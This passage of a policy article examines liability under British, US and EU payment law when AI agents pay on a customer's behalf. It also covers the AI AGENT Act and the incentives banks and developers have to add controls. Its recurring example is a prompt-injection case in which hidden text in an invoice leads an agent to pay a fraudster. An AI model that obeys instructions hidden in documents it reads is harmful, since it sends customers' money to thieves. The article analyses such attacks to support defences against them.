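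The second regime, which began in October 2024, requires payment firms to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud. It covers consumers, charities and microenterprises, so a three-person firm qualifies. But the regime defines a scam as one where the fraudster must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only the AI agent. RUSI says the payment may be too authorised for the first regime and not human-led enough for the second.

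The owner would probably have a better claim if a thief had phoned them in a clone of the timber merchant's voice, given them new bank details and persuaded them to send the £900. That payment would fit the definition of a scam, and the owner could expect a refund unless the bank showed that the owner had been grossly negligent. A refund for the same loss might therefore depend on whether the thief deceived the owner or the AI agent.

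Other cases fall in between. RUSI reports that ChatGPT's answers to shopping queries included copycat websites of Russell & Bromley, a shoe brand whose own site had closed. A customer who pays one of those sites by bank transfer has made the decision personally, although software supplied the bad information, so this looks more like a case of customer deception than the invoice case does.

Retailers face the same uncertainty about who is liable. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers, reports that merchants believe agents are already buying from them. It treats liability as an open question that the FCA's Mills Review will need to address.

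### The United States and the European Union

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The consumer's loss is limited to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or other means of access within two business days of learning of the loss or theft, and generally to $500 if they report it later. They can lose this limit if they don't report unauthorised transfers on a statement within 60 days.

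Under an exception in Regulation E, if a consumer gave someone the means of access to an account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, reads this to mean that consumers may be liable for their AI agents' mistakes, including payments the consumers never intended.

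The banks' reading isn't the only possible one. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so a court might have to decide whether a customer who types a password into an assistant has given it to the developer, and whether the agent or the thief started a transfer that hidden text caused. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. A bank can't settle the question through its own terms, because the Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights, but that ban doesn't help customers where the exception has already removed the right.

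In the United States, whether Regulation E protects a customer deceived by a deepfake generally depends on who sends the money. If a caller with a cloned voice tricks the customer into revealing a password and then uses it to send the money, the transfer is unauthorised, because the caller obtained access by fraud. If the caller persuades the customer to send the money, Regulation E generally gives no refund. The regulation covers only consumer accounts, so an American joinery firm would have to rely on other law and its contract with the bank.

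The EU's current rules on unauthorised payments resemble Britain's. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a replacement, the Payment Services Regulation. It adds a refund for consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their payment provider, if they report the fraud to the police and the provider. The refund would cover fraud that uses a cloned voice to impersonate the bank's fraud department, but not a supplier or a relative, although a provider without adequate fraud controls may also have to cover losses.

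The Parliament's summary of the agreement adds that a payment counts as unauthorised if a fraudster starts or changes it. A misled customer might argue that hidden text in an invoice changed the payment. The bank might answer that the order reached it unaltered and that the customer's software chose the payee.

| What happened | Britain | United States, personal account | EU, revised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
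| Hidden text misled an agent that the customer had allowed to pay | Unclear under both regimes | Probably the customer's loss, on the banks' reading | Unclear |
| A deepfake persuaded the customer to send the money | Refund for consumers, charities and microenterprises | Usually the customer's loss | Refund for consumers if the fake posed as their payment provider |
| A deepfake caller obtained the password and sent the money | Usually the bank's loss | Mostly the bank's loss if the customer reports it in time | Usually the bank's loss |

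### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill that US Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced on 21 July 2026, would set some standards for agents that act on a customer's behalf. Luitel explains that it defines a "custodial user agent" as one that a user has authorised in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. Such agents would generally have to keep real-time records of what they do for users. The bill also directs NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority and for keeping auditable records.

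A shared password probably wouldn't meet that definition, because it isn't limited and the customer can revoke it only by changing the password everywhere. Delegated access fits the definition much better.

Luitel's main criticism is that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. In the shirt example, the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service could each produce accurate records, and still no one could connect the charge to the customer's instruction. Luitel proposes that the provider turn each customer request into explicit limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", show them to the customer for approval, and sign them. Every request the agent makes would include a reference number unique to that task. The retailer would check the signed limits before taking payment, and all three companies would store the same number. AP2's records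 provide part of this chain of evidence, but they don't determine who bears the loss.

This would have stopped the shirt purchase, but it would help with the invoice only if the signed limit included an account number that didn't come from the invoice, as the firm's own list of payees does.

NIST's work may take longer to reach customers' agents. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper on agents' identity and permissions, but the first phase of the work covers agents that operate inside organisations. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, which is how a bank would see a customer's assistant.

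The bill was still a proposal when Luitel wrote about it in late August. In late October, Representative Sam Liccardo was still calling on Congress to decide who is liable when agents exceed their authority. His post appears in LampLighter's *Bank of America* (2026), an entry on a news discussion site. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Warner would then have to introduce it again. The Consumer Bankers Association identifies gaps in existing law but doesn't call for immediate new regulation.

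### Who has a reason to pay for better checks?

Whoever bears the loss has the most reason to prevent it, but may not be able to. Invented numbers show how much the liability rule matters. Suppose a bank's customers make a million payments through agents each year, and 50 of them, averaging £900, go to thieves, for a total loss of £45,000. A system of limited tokens and payee checks would cost the bank £20,000 a year and prevent 80% of the loss, or £36,000, which is £16,000 more than it costs.

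The bank gains from buying it only if:

s × £36,000 > £20,000

Here s is the share of the loss that the bank bears.

| Who bears the loss | What the bank saves by buying the system | Does it pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, all of it | £36,000 | Yes |
| The bank and the recipient's bank, half each | £18,000 | No, it falls £2,000 short |
| The customer | £0 | No |

Britain's reimbursement rules split refunds equally between the paying and receiving firms. This gives the receiving bank a reason to check who opens its accounts, which the paying bank can't do. But the split can also leave each bank with too little reason to buy a system that would benefit both, as the second row shows. The two banks could share the cost of the system, or a regulator could require it.

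If customers bear the loss, as the Bank of America email suggests, they have a reason to be careful with passwords and to set low limits, but they can't build a token system for the bank or retrain the agent's model. The joinery firm is unlikely to switch banks over an expected loss of 4.5 pence per payment, although a single bad invoice would cost it £900. The bank might still invest in security to protect its reputation or to attract customers who want to use agents.

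Making the bank fully liable has a drawback too, because the bank could avoid the £45,000 loss for almost nothing by blocking every agent, which would also protect its cheap deposits. Full liability would therefore need to be combined with a right of access for agents that identify themselves and stay within limits. Otherwise customers might go back to sharing passwords in ways that are harder for banks to detect.

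The agent's developer is best placed to train the model, filter what it reads and keep invoices from changing its plan. A developer that had to repay the £900 would have a reason to do all three, and to ask banks for tokens instead of collecting passwords. But a small developer might be unable to pay if one attack worked on thousands of customers at once, so regulators might have to require insurance.

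Lawmakers could also assign each loss to whoever ran the control that failed. The developer would pay if its agent ignored a recorded limit, the bank if it accepted a payment outside that limit, and the customer if they set the limit carelessly. This would give each party a reason to improve its own controls, but it depends on a record of the limit that none of them can change undetected after the payment.
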